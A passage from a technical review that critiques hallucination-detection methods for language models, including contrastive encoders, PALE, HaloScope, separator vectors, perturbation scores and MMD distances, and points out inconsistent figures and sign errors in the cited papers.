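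Velocity and acceleration did not support the hypothesis. Mean velocity was 0.263 in both classes, a turn of about 15 degrees per layer, and mean acceleration was 0.342 in both. In a second evaluation on 500 items, hallucinated paths oscillated somewhat more (|*d*| = 0.50). The large differences were all in alignment, which the loss directly trains to differ between the classes, and in measures derived from it.

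Mir also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Configuration | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.922 | 0.959 |
| Without statistical testing | 0.908 | 0.947 |
| Without velocity and acceleration | 0.896 | 0.938 |
| Without layer-wise analysis | 0.845 | 0.901 |
| Final layer only | 0.784 | 0.846 |
| Without the alignment projection | 0.734 | 0.812 |

The alignment projection matters most. The two smallest drops in AUROC, 0.012 and 0.021, could be noise if they were measured on the 200 validation items, where an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.016. A significance test compares groups of responses, so it is unclear how it could improve the score of a single response.

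Some of Mir's reported numbers are inconsistent. Mir gives 256 dimensions and a margin of 0.3 when defining the method, but 512 dimensions and a margin of 0.2 in the training details. One plot shows average alignments of about −0.15 for factual and −0.20 for hallucinated statements, while the main results give 0.855 and −0.285 at the final layer. Mir's formula for *d*, applied to those final-layer averages and their listed standard deviations of 0.089 and 0.312, gives about 5.0, but Mir reports 2.87.

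The validation loss raises a more serious doubt. Mir reports a loss of about 0.33 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.73. With a margin of 0.2, an encoder that learned nothing and gave every statement a similarity of 0.4 would have a loss of 0.36, which is only slightly worse. The final-layer alignments in the main results would imply a loss of roughly 0.03. Perhaps those alignments include training items or come from a different run. The logistic regression may also improve on the encoder's accuracy by combining several layers. But without a separate test set, the AUROC of 0.96 is weak evidence of how well the method classifies new statements.

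### What the "ground-truth embedding" contains

Mir defines the "ground truth" as the sentence encoder's embedding of the response itself, although the name suggests a correct answer. If the response states that the French Revolution began in 1812, the "ground truth" is an embedding of that false claim, and the correct year, 1789, is not used. The truth of the response affects training only through the label, which determines whether the loss pulls the two outputs together or pushes them apart.

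The sentence encoder is also unlikely to add much knowledge. Developers train such encoders to place texts of similar meaning close together. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) offers the working hypothesis that answers with the same vocabulary and sentence structure therefore cluster whether or not they are true. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are close neighbours as answers to a question about Australia's capital. The study tests five encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

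Alignment is therefore a classifier's score, computed from two encodings of one text. It does not measure whether the model's hidden states have moved towards a fact or away from it. If Mir had swapped the labels before training, the same loss would have pulled the false statements towards their embeddings, and the plots would have shown falsehoods "converging" and truths "drifting".

The score need not depend on GPT-2. Suppose the first network maps every hidden state to the point (1, 0), while the second maps the embeddings of factual statements to (1, 0) and those of hallucinated statements to (−1, 0). The loss is then zero, and the score depends only on the sentence encoder's embeddings. One could test for this by replacing GPT-2's hidden states with a constant vector, retraining, and measuring how far the AUROC falls. Mir's ablations do not include this test.

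The results by layer give some reason to suspect such a shortcut. Mir found a large separation at all 13 layers, with a *d* of 2.45 at the first and 3.12 at the tenth. GPT-2 of this size has 12 layers, so the first of the 13 is presumably the input embedding, where each token's vector depends only on the token and its position. The model has not yet related "1812" to "French Revolution" at that point, so a strong separation there must come from the choice of words or from the sentence encoder.

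The standard deviation of final alignment is 3.5 times as large for hallucinated statements as for factual ones. Mir also interprets this difference as a property of truth, with factual statements on a compact surface and hallucinations scattered around it. The loss would tend to produce the difference whatever the labels meant, because it pushes the similarity of every factual item towards exactly 1 but only requires that of hallucinated items to be below the margin.

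If the separation depends on GPT-2's hidden states, the growth of alignment across layers indicates only where Mir's projection separates the two labels best. Mir applies the same projection at every layer, so a low score at an early layer could mean that the layer lacks the information or that it encodes the information differently.

### PALE and the Contrastive Mahalanobis Score

*Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PALE, a method motivated by the cost of labels and presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. PALE uses one language model to write training answers and another to process them. In most experiments, Claude writes the answers. With one prompt, it writes a helpful and detailed answer to a question. With another, it is given the question and the right answer, and is instructed to act as a "mature hallucination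 generator" and write a hallucinated answer. With a third prompt, a model chooses the better of two candidates.

This procedure needs no new human labels, but it uses the reference answers that come with the dataset. The two prompts also differ in more than whether they ask for a true answer. Only one asks for detail, and only one includes the right answer. Marín observes that falsehoods written on instruction carry traces of the instruction, and a detector could learn those traces.

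The second model, for example Llama 3.1, reads the answers, and PALE collects one response vector from each. The method section defines this as the mean over tokens, while the implementation section uses the last token. PALE then processes the true and hallucinated answers separately:

1. It computes the mean μ of the class and subtracts it from every response vector.
2. It applies singular value decomposition, which writes the resulting matrix as *Z* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. The columns of *V* are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the answers vary along them.
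3. It keeps the first five directions and computes the covariance matrix *C* = *V*Σ²*V*ᵀ/*N*, where *N* is the number of answers.

A matrix built from five directions has no ordinary inverse in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the Mahalanobis distance presumably uses only those five. That distance would then be the square root of Σⱼ (*v*ⱼ·(*z* − μ))²/λⱼ, where λⱼ is the variance along direction *v*ⱼ. The Contrastive Mahalanobis Score is the difference between a response's distances to the two classes.

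Suppose that both classes vary along the same two directions. True answers have mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 1, and hallucinated answers have mean (3, 0) and variances 1 and 4. A new response at (2, 2) is √(4/4 + 4/1) ≈ 2.24 from the true class and √(1/1 + 4/4) ≈ 1.41 from the hallucinated class, so it is closer to the hallucinated class. The published formula subtracts the true distance from the hallucinated one and gives −0.82, although Li, Zhang and colleagues state that higher scores indicate hallucination. Their examples match that statement. For a question about where the company that bought the car maker Aixam is based, the correct answer, "Roseau, Minnesota, USA", scores −0.213 and the wrong answer, "Aix-les-Bains, Savoie", scores 0.736. The formula probably has the subtraction reversed.

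In PALE, "contrastive" refers to subtracting one distance from another. The method has no contrastive loss and no trained encoder. It computes the means, directions and variances directly from the supplied answers and leaves both language models unchanged. The published algorithm begins by giving a network random weights but never uses it afterwards. Li, Zhang and colleagues do tune the number of directions and the cut-off of 0.15 on validation data.

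Because each class has its own covariance matrix, the boundary between the classes can be curved, whereas a shared matrix and squared distances would make it flat. However, a widely scattered class produces small Mahalanobis distances over a large region. If hallucinated answers vary more than true ones, the score will be biased towards the hallucinated class, and a single cut-off can only partly correct this. Using only the five directions along which answers of one class vary most may also lose information, because the two classes may differ along other directions. In the hidden states that Lee and colleagues studied, the mean-shift direction accounted for less than 3% of the variance.

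PALE learns from supplied answers, but Li, Zhang and colleagues tested it on the reading model's own answers to the held-out 25% of questions. They counted an answer as truthful if BLEURT, a trained measure of text similarity, scored it above 0.5 against the reference. CoQA consists of conversational questions, and TyDi QA comes from a multilingual collection. The table gives PALE's AUROC, followed in brackets by that of HaloScope, an earlier detector that learns from unlabelled answers.

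| Reading model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.732 (0.702) | 0.802 (0.761) | 0.579 (0.555) | 0.853 (0.784) |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.742 (0.678) | 0.743 (0.654) | 0.786 (0.672) | 0.815 (0.724) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.837 (0.734) | 0.783 (0.707) | 0.790 (0.706) | 0.728 (0.675) |

The headline improvement of 6.55 points is PALE's average gain over HaloScope on TruthfulQA across the three models. Other methods beat PALE in some tests. With Llama on TruthfulQA, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.818. On CoQA, a measure of word overlap between several sampled answers scored 0.744, compared with PALE's 0.579. Using models about twice the size raised PALE's scores by 0.004 to 0.023.

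PALE's scores changed little when GPT-4o judged the answers in place of BLEURT. With Llama, they rose from 0.732 to 0.760 on TruthfulQA and fell from 0.853 to 0.805 on TyDi QA. The score for perplexity, a baseline that uses only word probabilities, fell from 0.785 to 0.531 on TyDi QA. PALE's results therefore do not seem to depend heavily on BLEURT's particular errors.

In the ablations, changing the writing model or prompt wording made little difference, and the middle layers worked best. Using both classes raised average AUROC by 11.7% over using true answers alone and by 39.0% over using hallucinated answers alone. Distance from the true answers thus seems more informative than distance from the hallucinated ones, as expected if true answers resemble one another more than errors do. With Llama, the score also outperformed a direct binary classifier on all four datasets.

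Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained PALE on one dataset and tested it on another. AUROC averaged 0.69 over the twelve pairs of different datasets, compared with 0.74 when PALE was trained and tested on the same dataset. The choice of test set affected AUROC more than the choice of training set. Across training sets, AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.85 on TyDi QA and from 0.47 to 0.58 on CoQA.

### Reading an error and making one

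If a detector separates true from false supplied answers on new questions, and differences in wording do not explain the result, then the language model processes true and false text differently. This does not establish that the same difference exists when the model itself makes an error.

A model has the same hidden states, apart from rounding, whether it writes a text or reads it, so the reason lies elsewhere. For example, if a model writes that the French Revolution began in 1812, a researcher can reproduce its hidden states later by feeding the same question and answer back to it. CH-Wang and colleagues use this method to recover the hidden states of finished responses.

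Training on supplied answers changes which falsehoods the encoder sees. A model that would have answered 1789 gives "1812" a low probability, and its hidden states after reading that year may reflect the mismatch. If the model writes "1812" itself, it usually gave that year a fairly high probability, so there may be no mismatch to detect. An encoder trained on supplied answers could therefore learn to recognise text the model would not have written, which would work well except when the model gave its own false answer a high probability.

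CH-Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's hidden states can be used to detect errors the model did not make itself. They fed the responses of Llama 2 13B to the 7B and 70B versions and trained new probes on their hidden states. These probes detected errors about as well as probes on the 13B model's own hidden states. In these tasks the source text was in the prompt, so each model could compare the response with it, which is not possible when an answer comes from memory.

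PALE's results suggest that some of what a detector learns from supplied text carries over to answers the model writes itself, though unevenly across datasets. The loss can be large. In *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a probe's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 with supplied answers to 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

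## Encoders trained on the model's own answers

A detector trained on a model's own answers learns from the kind of error it will later have to find. In *HaloScope*, Du, Xiao and Li (2024) measured the effect on contrast-consistent search, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, by training it once on human-written answers and once on answers from the model under test. Training on the model's own answers raised AUROC from 0.613 to 0.680 for Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA, and gave the better result in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

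Someone has to label the model's own answers, and they rarely include both a true and a false answer to the same question. A detector can therefore do fairly well by recognising which questions the model tends to get wrong.

### HaloScope and its pseudo-labels

HaloScope trains a classifier without labelled training answers. Du and colleagues take the last token's hidden state for each answer, subtract the average over all answers, and use singular value decomposition to find the directions *v*ⱼ along which the answers vary most. Each answer *f* then gets the score

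ζ = (1/*k*) Σⱼ σⱼ (*f*·*v*ⱼ)²,

where *k* is the number of directions and the singular value σⱼ is larger for directions with more variation. Answers above a threshold count as hallucinated and the rest as true. A small neural network with one intermediate layer of 1,024 units learns from these provisional labels, or pseudo-labels.

The method assumes that most answers are true and lie near the average, while hallucinated ones lie farther out. If four answers have coordinates 1, 2, 2 and −5 along a single direction, their squares are 1, 4, 4 and 25, and a threshold of 10 marks only the last as hallucinated. But if that direction mainly reflects answer length, the method has only found an answer of unusual length. As with PALE, the directions of greatest variation might not include the mean-shift direction.

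With Llama-2-7B-chat, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on the real labels. HaloScope scored 0.774 on TriviaQA, 0.764 on CoQA and 0.940 on TyDi QA. Du and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold, so the method is not entirely label-free.

### The Truthfulness Separator Vector

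Park and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on HaloScope, presented the Truthfulness Separator Vector at the ICML conference in 2025. It does without a separate encoder. They add one trained vector to the hidden states at an intermediate layer and let the model's own later layers do the encoding. The first phase of training uses a few labelled answers, 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for the other datasets:

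1. The model answers a question, then processes the question and its answer again.
2. At the chosen layer, the method adds λ*v* to the hidden state of every token. The vector *v* has 4,096 entries for Llama-3.1-8B, and the strength λ is 5.
3. The later layers process the altered states. The response vector *r* is the last token's state at the final layer, rescaled to length one.
4. The prototype softmax, with a concentration κ of 10, turns *r* into a probability that the answer is true. The gradient of the loss passes back through the later layers but changes only *v*.
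5. Each prototype μ moves slightly towards the current mean *r̄* of its class: μ ← normalise(0.99μ + 0.01*r̄*).

The method adds the same vector to every answer, which shifts them all equally and leaves the distances between them unchanged at that layer. Later non-linear steps can then separate the true answers from the hallucinated ones. Suppose a later step sets negative numbers to zero, and a true answer has the value −1 and a hallucinated one −3. Both become zero. If the method first adds 2, the values are 1 and −1, and the same step turns them into 1 and 0.

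Adding the vector leaves the model's weights unchanged, and removing it restores the model's normal behaviour. But the score is based on different hidden states from the ones the model computed when it answered. Good separation on new answers therefore shows that the later layers can separate true from hallucinated answers when a suitable vector is added, but it doesn't show whether they do so while the model is answering.

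In the second phase, Park and colleagues add unlabelled answers. They label these using optimal transport, because giving each answer its more probable label might mark nearly all of them as true. Optimal transport assigns items to groups of fixed total size while minimizing the total penalty. Here, the penalty for giving answer *m* the label *c* is −log *p*(*c*), and the class totals must match the ratio of true to hallucinated answers in the small labelled set. An entropy term with a weight of 0.05 keeps the assignment slightly soft and allows a fast solution with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which raises the probabilities to the power 1/0.05 = 20 and then alternately rescales the rows and columns of the assignment table.

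For example, suppose the detector estimates that four unlabelled answers have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being true, and half the labelled answers are hallucinated. The fixed ratio then puts the last two in the hallucinated class, even though both have probabilities above 0.5.

A confidence filter removes most such cases. It computes the cross-entropy between each answer's assigned label and the detector's prediction, and keeps the answers with the lowest values. For these answers, the values are about 0.11, 0.22, 1.20 and 0.92. Park and colleagues keep 128 answers, add them to the labelled set and train again. Of the retained pseudo-labels, 95.3% were correct on TruthfulQA and 89.1% on TriviaQA.

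The ratio is uncertain, since a proportion estimated from 32 answers has a standard error of up to nine percentage points. This uncertainty seems to have little effect on performance, since AUROC on TruthfulQA fell only from 0.842 to 0.821 when Park and colleagues chose labelled answers in the reverse of the true proportions.

### What the vector adds

The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. SciQ contains science questions, and NQ Open contains questions that people typed into a search engine. "Few" means 32 labelled training answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for the other datasets.

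| Detector | Training labels | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator vector | few | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Separator vector, first phase only | few | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| Separator vector | all | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |
| Prototypes without the vector | few | 0.520 | 0.502 | 0.571 | 0.521 |
| SAPLMA | all | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
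| HaloScope | none | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |

With 32 labels, the vector came within 0.013 of its fully labelled version on TruthfulQA and beat SAPLMA, which had labels for the whole training set. As with HaloScope, though, choosing the layer and other settings took another 100 labelled answers, so the method needed 132 in total. The TruthfulQA test set has only about 204 answers, so an AUROC near 0.84 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The published error of 0.002 covers only variation between random seeds.

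Training more parameters did not help. Park and colleagues applied the same training procedure to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, with 3.4 million trainable parameters, and it scored 0.836 on TruthfulQA and 0.820 on TriviaQA. Using a larger language model did not always help either. With Llama-3.1-70B, the vector scored 0.766 on TruthfulQA and 0.750 on SciQ, which was lower than with the 8B model but higher than SAPLMA.

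For the row without the vector, Park and colleagues fitted prototypes to the ordinary final-layer states and got scores close to chance. They conclude that the vector makes the states separable, but the prototypes' random starting values may also explain the result. The published algorithm updates the prototypes 20 times in each phase, and every update keeps 99% of the old prototype, so about 82% of the random start remains after 20 updates and about 67% after 40. Prototypes this close to random could give an AUROC near 0.5 even if the ordinary states differed clearly between the classes. Training *v* can compensate by moving the states to fit the prototypes, but without the vector the states stay fixed.

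SAPLMA scored 0.782 using the model's unaltered states, which also indicates that those states contain usable information. A better control would replace the moving average with the plain class means or train a linear probe on the same final-layer states. Without such a control, the gap between 0.52 and 0.84 overstates what the vector contributes.

Park and colleagues also trained the vector on TruthfulQA and tested it on TriviaQA. It scored 0.798, compared with 0.840 when trained on TriviaQA itself. This is a good result, but it covers only one pair of datasets, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reaches a much less favourable conclusion about such detectors in general. *TPA* (2025) reports a later comparison on RAGTruth, in which the separator vector scored between 0.66 and 0.81 with three Llama models.

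### What a similarity label lets through

In the main experiments, an answer counts as true if its BLEURT similarity to a reference answer exceeds 0.5, the same rule as in PALE's tests. Like word overlap, BLEURT can score a correct paraphrase too low and a false answer too high when it differs from the reference in a single name or number. The pseudo-labels extend these errors to new answers, and a detector that learns the errors scores higher on the test set because the test labels follow the same rule.

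Park and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge of whether an answer matched the references.

| Model and dataset | Vector, BLEURT labels | Vector, GPT-4o labels | SAPLMA, BLEURT labels | SAPLMA, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.842 | 0.751 | 0.782 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.858 | 0.816 | 0.773 | 0.726 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.817 | 0.677 |
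| Qwen-2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.820 | 0.856 | 0.815 | 0.796 |

The vector outscored SAPLMA in all four cases, so its advantage does not seem to depend on BLEURT. But on TruthfulQA with Llama, its score fell by 0.091 when the judge changed, which is more than its lead over SAPLMA under either judge. Part of the headline result of 0.842 may therefore reflect how BLEURT scores answers.

All these answers are also short. Park and colleagues suggest splitting longer ones into several brief question-answer pairs, but did not test this. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering, and warns that a detector may learn the style of the reasoning instead of signs that the answer is correct.

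### Measuring how far an answer moves

In *Shaking to Reveal*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) add a disturbance to the text and measure how much the hidden state changes. They expect the change to be larger for a true answer than for a hallucinated one. They reason that the model holds a correct answer with high confidence, based on evidence that noise can obscure, whereas a hallucinated answer has little evidence to obscure.

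The disturbance begins as a short stylistic sentence that the language model writes for each question and answer, with instructions not to change the meaning. The method inserts this sentence between the answer and a final prompt asking whether the answer is true or false. A small network then computes an adjustment from the question and answer and adds it to the sentence's token embeddings, so the resulting "noise prompt" no longer corresponds to actual words.

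The language model processes the text with and without the noise. From each run the method takes the last token's hidden state at a middle layer, and a three-layer encoder maps it to a new vector. With *c* as the cosine similarity of the two encoded vectors, the loss is

- max(0, *c* − 0.3) for a true answer,
- max(0, 0.7 − *c*) for a hallucinated answer.

True answers add to the loss until their cosine falls to 0.3, and hallucinated answers add to it until their cosine rises to 0.7. Training adjusts both the encoder and the network that generates the noise. A new answer's score is 1 − *c*, and a low score indicates hallucination. Like Mir's loss, this one always compares two vectors from the same response.

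Luo and colleagues trained on 100 labelled answers per dataset. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rated each answer's similarity to the reference answers, and answers that scored above 0.5 counted as true. They mainly compare their method with a baseline they call a linear probe and attribute to Azaria and Mitchell, whose own classifier was not linear.

| Language model | Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA | Average |
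|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Perturbation | 0.734 | 0.791 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Llama-3-8B | Probe baseline | 0.687 | 0.755 | 0.706 | 0.719 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perturbation | 0.720 | 0.740 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe baseline | 0.706 | 0.632 | 0.685 | 0.697 | 0.680 |

The perturbation method had the best average with both models, though it did not have the best result on every dataset. With Llama on CoQA, SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers, scored 0.787. On TyDi QA, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.767.

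The lead over the probe baseline also depends on how the answers are labelled. With Llama, it averaged 0.037 when DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, 0.018 with ROUGE-L and 0.009 with BLEURT. The lead also shrank with more training data. On TruthfulQA, the perturbation method led by 0.048 with 100 labelled answers but by only 0.004 with 512, where the scores were 0.772 and 0.767. These figures are noisy, since the baseline gained 0.027 when the training set grew from 500 to 512 answers, but they suggest that the method helps most when there are very few labels.

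The encoder improves detection more than the adaptive noise does. Removing the encoder lowered average AUROC with Llama from 0.754 to 0.658. Replacing the adaptive noise with one fixed prompt for all answers lowered it to 0.709, and a single learned prompt gave 0.716. The encoder may therefore be working largely as an ordinary classifier. It could recognise features of hallucinated answers in the undisturbed state and map those answers to a region where no disturbance makes much difference. The score would then be low for hallucinated answers even if noise moved the original hidden states of both classes equally. A useful comparison would be a classifier trained on the same labels, with both the disturbed and undisturbed hidden states as input.

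Luo and colleagues tried to test their claim about direction by swapping the two thresholds, setting 0.7 for true answers and 0.3 for hallucinated ones. They describe this as encouraging the opposite behaviour. Average AUROC fell to 0.676, but with the loss as published, the swap does not reverse the objective.

| Cosine *c* | Original loss if true | Original loss if hallucinated | Exchanged loss if true | Exchanged loss if hallucinated |
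|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

After the exchange, the loss still pushes true answers towards a lower cosine and hallucinated answers towards a higher one, but it stops sooner, and any cosine between 0.3 and 0.7 satisfies it for both classes. The drop in AUROC is what a weaker version of the same objective would produce. Reversing the objective would require exchanging the labels during training and then reversing the score. If that detector worked about as well as the original, the claim that true answers naturally move more would lose its support.

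It is just as plausible that a correct answer should resist disturbance better than a false one, since methods that sample several answers rely on a model being more consistent when it is right.

### Comparing the prompt with the response

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents included in its prompt, so a detector can compare the response with that prompt. *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG* (Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt's tokens as one cloud of points and the response's tokens as another, and measures the distance between the clouds. The points come from individual attention heads, the components within each layer that combine information from different tokens.

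The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It depends on a kernel, a function *k* that gives a high value to two similar points. For prompt tokens *x* and response tokens *y*,

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*),

where the first two averages cover pairs of different tokens. It is large when tokens resemble others from their own text more than tokens from the other text.

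Suppose each token has a single coordinate and the kernel is exp(−|*x* − *y*|). If the prompt's tokens lie at 0 and 1 and the response's at 3 and 4, the average kernel value is 0.37 within each text and 0.06 between them, so MMD² is about 0.61. If the response's tokens lie at 1 and 2 instead, the average between the texts rises to 0.47 and MMD² falls to −0.20. The estimate can be negative because it leaves out each token's similarity to itself.

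A trainable kernel passes the tokens' vectors through a small network, then measures their similarity. The network serves as the encoder, and training changes which differences between prompt and response affect the distance. In the first version of their work, from June 2025, Oblovatny and colleagues trained such kernels to put grounded responses, those that the documents support, farther from their prompts than hallucinated ones.

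The researchers' main finding, which surprised them, was that hallucinated responses lay closer to their prompts than true ones did. They attributed this to lazy generation, in which the model superficially rephrases the prompt instead of working out an answer. They therefore used the negative of the distance between prompt and response as the hallucination score, so a smaller distance gave a higher score.

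A later version reports the opposite, that hallucinated responses lie farther from their prompts, and attributes this to the responses containing information missing from the documents. It also replaces the trainable kernel with a fixed one, exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖₁/σ), where ‖*x* − *y*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates and σ is the median distance between tokens.

The score has also changed to one minus a p-value, averaged over the selected heads. The method generates 2,048 random values of MMD² that approximate those expected if prompt and response came from the same distribution. The p-value is the share of these values at least as large as the observed one. The table gives AUROC for the later version.

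| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, question answering | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| CoQA | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The high scores are all on short answers to reading-comprehension questions. On RAGTruth, where human annotators marked the errors, the method is often no better than a simple measure of the uncertainty in the model's word probabilities. That simple measure scored 0.68, 0.65 and 0.62 on question answering. The later version also includes the news-summary dataset XSum, but the XSum figures in its main results are identical to the SQuAD figures for every method. In the ablations, the XSum scores are only 0.55 to 0.60.

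### Why the sign reversed

Both versions use RAGTruth, CoQA and SQuAD with the same numbers of hallucinated and grounded responses, so a change in data does not explain the reversal. The most likely cause is the selection of attention heads.

Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and the method uses at most six. Oblovatny and colleagues choose them by subtracting each head's average score for grounded responses from its average score for labelled hallucinated ones, then ranking the heads by this difference. In the first version, the score is the negative of the distance between response and prompt, so the top heads are those where hallucinated responses lie closest to their prompts relative to grounded ones. In the later version, the score rises with distance, so the top heads are those where hallucinated responses lie farthest from their prompts relative to grounded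 ones.

If both kinds of head exist, each version will select the kind it targets. The selected heads would show the expected sign on the labelled data even if no head carried any signal. Among 1,024 independent heads, the six most positive chance differences would average nearly three standard errors above zero, and the six most negative would average as far below. A good AUROC on separate test responses rules out chance, but it shows only that the selected heads differ in that direction on that dataset.

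The later version contains evidence that the sign depends on the heads. Without using hallucination labels, Oblovatny and colleagues also selected heads on natural language inference datasets, which label whether one sentence follows from another. They then applied the same distance score to SQuAD.

| Dataset used to select heads | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
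| MNLI | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score usually ranks a pair in the wrong order. With the heads selected on MNLI, hallucinated SQuAD answers therefore tended to lie closer to their prompts than grounded ones did, as in the first version. With the heads selected on SNLI and nothing else changed, the hallucinated answers lay farther away, very clearly so for two of the models.

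The p-value may have contributed too. For the same underlying distance, a longer response usually gives a smaller p-value because it has more tokens, so the new score partly measures length. On the RAGTruth summaries, the raw distance scored 0.46 with Llama-2-7B and 0.48 with Llama-2-13B, while the p-value score reached 0.53 and 0.55. These differences are about as large as the reported variation between data splits, but the raw distance scored below 0.5 with both models and the p-value scored above it.

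Both explanations are reasonable for some responses. A response that copies an irrelevant sentence from the document and presents it as the answer is hallucinated, but it will probably lie close to the prompt. A response that invents a restaurant's payment policy adds something new and may lie farther away. Grounded answers can also copy the document or reword it heavily. A plausible explanation for one sign is therefore weak evidence, because the other sign has an equally plausible explanation.

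The sign of the difference in distance means even less when the kernel or encoder is trained, because the loss specifies which class should end up farther away. Testing whether hallucinated responses lie nearer to their prompts would require fixing the kernel and the heads before looking at any labels, matching the responses for length, and reporting the difference for every head instead of the best six.

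## How much of the separation the wording explains

A language model computes its hidden states from the text it receives, so an encoder trained on them can learn from the wording as easily as from knowledge stored in the model. A text-only control helps distinguish the two. It is a second encoder trained with the same responses, labels and loss, but on the output of a small text encoder such as BERT instead of the hidden states. If it separates the classes equally well, the first encoder's score is no evidence about the language model's internal state, because the second matched it without access to that state.

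The opposite result, where hidden states do better, is harder to interpret. The hidden states may encode which answers are false, or the language model may just process text better than the small encoder does.

### The same losses on text encoders

Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. They collected three true and eight false answers to each of 2,000 biomedical questions. Llama 2 13B wrote nearly all of the answers. They embedded each answer with BERT, without the question, and trained a two-layer network on the embeddings with Khosla and colleagues' supervised contrastive loss. A graph network, which uses information from similar answers to classify each one, then sorted the answers into four classes, one for hallucinated answers and three for true answers of different origin.

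Contrastive training raised average recall over the four classes from 0.51 to 0.82 on the training answers, but only from 0.48 to 0.51 on the test answers. Guessing gives 0.25, and a nearest-neighbour vote in the contrastive space scored 0.24 on validation data. The test scores are probably too high, because Nonkes and colleagues split the data by answer rather than by question, so for most test answers, the training set included other answers to the same question. Three of the four classes contain only true answers, so part of the task was to recognise how an answer was produced.

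Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, applied a triplet loss to RAGTruth. The anchor is the input text, the positive is a faithful response to it, and the negative is a hallucinated one, so all three share a topic. The embeddings come from RoBERTa, a text encoder with 125 million parameters, and an ordinary classifier trained alongside it labels responses as faithful or hallucinated.

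The F1 score was 69.5% with the triplet loss and 66.8% without it. Prompting GPT-4o for a verdict gave 68.8%, and flagging every response would give about 58%. The triplet loss raised recall from 58.2% to 83.1% but lowered precision from 78.3% to 59.8%, so a lower cut-off might have given the classifier trained without it a similar gain. With Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model, the loss made no real difference (68.6% against 68.5%). The published figures for question answering also contain an error, because a precision of 62.7% and a recall of 88.7% imply an F1 of 73.5%, not the reported 60.4%.

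Yamada and Arase also plotted the cosine distance from each input to its responses. The curves for faithful and hallucinated responses almost coincided before contrastive training and had clearly separate peaks afterwards. RoBERTa wrote none of these responses, so such a plot can't by itself be evidence about the state of the model that wrote them.

### A loss with the wrong sign

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, chose their pairs more carefully. Their encoder, DeBERTa, reads a document together with a claim about it. The positives are paraphrases of the same document and claim, made by translating the text into French, Spanish or Chinese and back. The negatives are claims about the same document with the opposite label. The loss therefore does not depend on all true claims, or all false ones, resembling one another.

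The published loss is max(0, *d*⁺ − *d*⁻ + α), with a margin α of 1.5. It has the same form as FaceNet's triplet loss, in which *d* is a distance, but Lin, Hong and colleagues define *d*⁺ and *d*⁻ as the cosine similarities of the positive and negative pairs. If training succeeded completely, paraphrases would coincide (a cosine of 1) and claims with opposite labels would point in opposite directions (a cosine of −1).

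| Meaning of *d* | *d*⁺ | *d*⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, as defined | 1 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Cosine distance, 1 − cosine | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the loss used similarities, the best arrangement would have the highest possible loss and training would push paraphrases apart, so the code presumably uses distances. The results don't show whether it does, because a second stage of training adjusts the whole encoder again as an ordinary classifier.

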